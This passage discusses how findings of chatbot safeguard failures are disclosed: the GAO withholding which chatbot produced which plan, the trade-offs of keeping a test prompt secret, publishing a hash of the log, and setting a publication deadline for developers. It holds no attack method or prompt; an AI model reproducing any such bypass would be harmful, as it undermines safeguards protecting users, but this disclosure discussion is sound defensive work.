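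The GAO also declined to say which chatbot had produced which plan because, Raw Story reports, the agency wanted to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. Naming the chatbots might have helped an attacker choose one, but withholding the names makes it harder for customers to compare the products and for outsiders to check whether a particular company has fixed its chatbot.

Withholding the prompt also has a drawback, because outsiders can't repeat the test and may suspect that the host made it up. To reduce that suspicion, the host could give the complete log to an independent researcher as well as the developer. The host could also publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the prompt, and if the host later releases the log, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the file is unchanged.

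In case the developer doesn't answer, it is fairer for the host to set a publication date at the start than to wait indefinitely. Customers may be relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. When the date arrives, the host can publish the outcome and still withhold the prompt. For PageTurner, the host could publish the prompt too, because a copycat could do nothing worse than spoil a novel.
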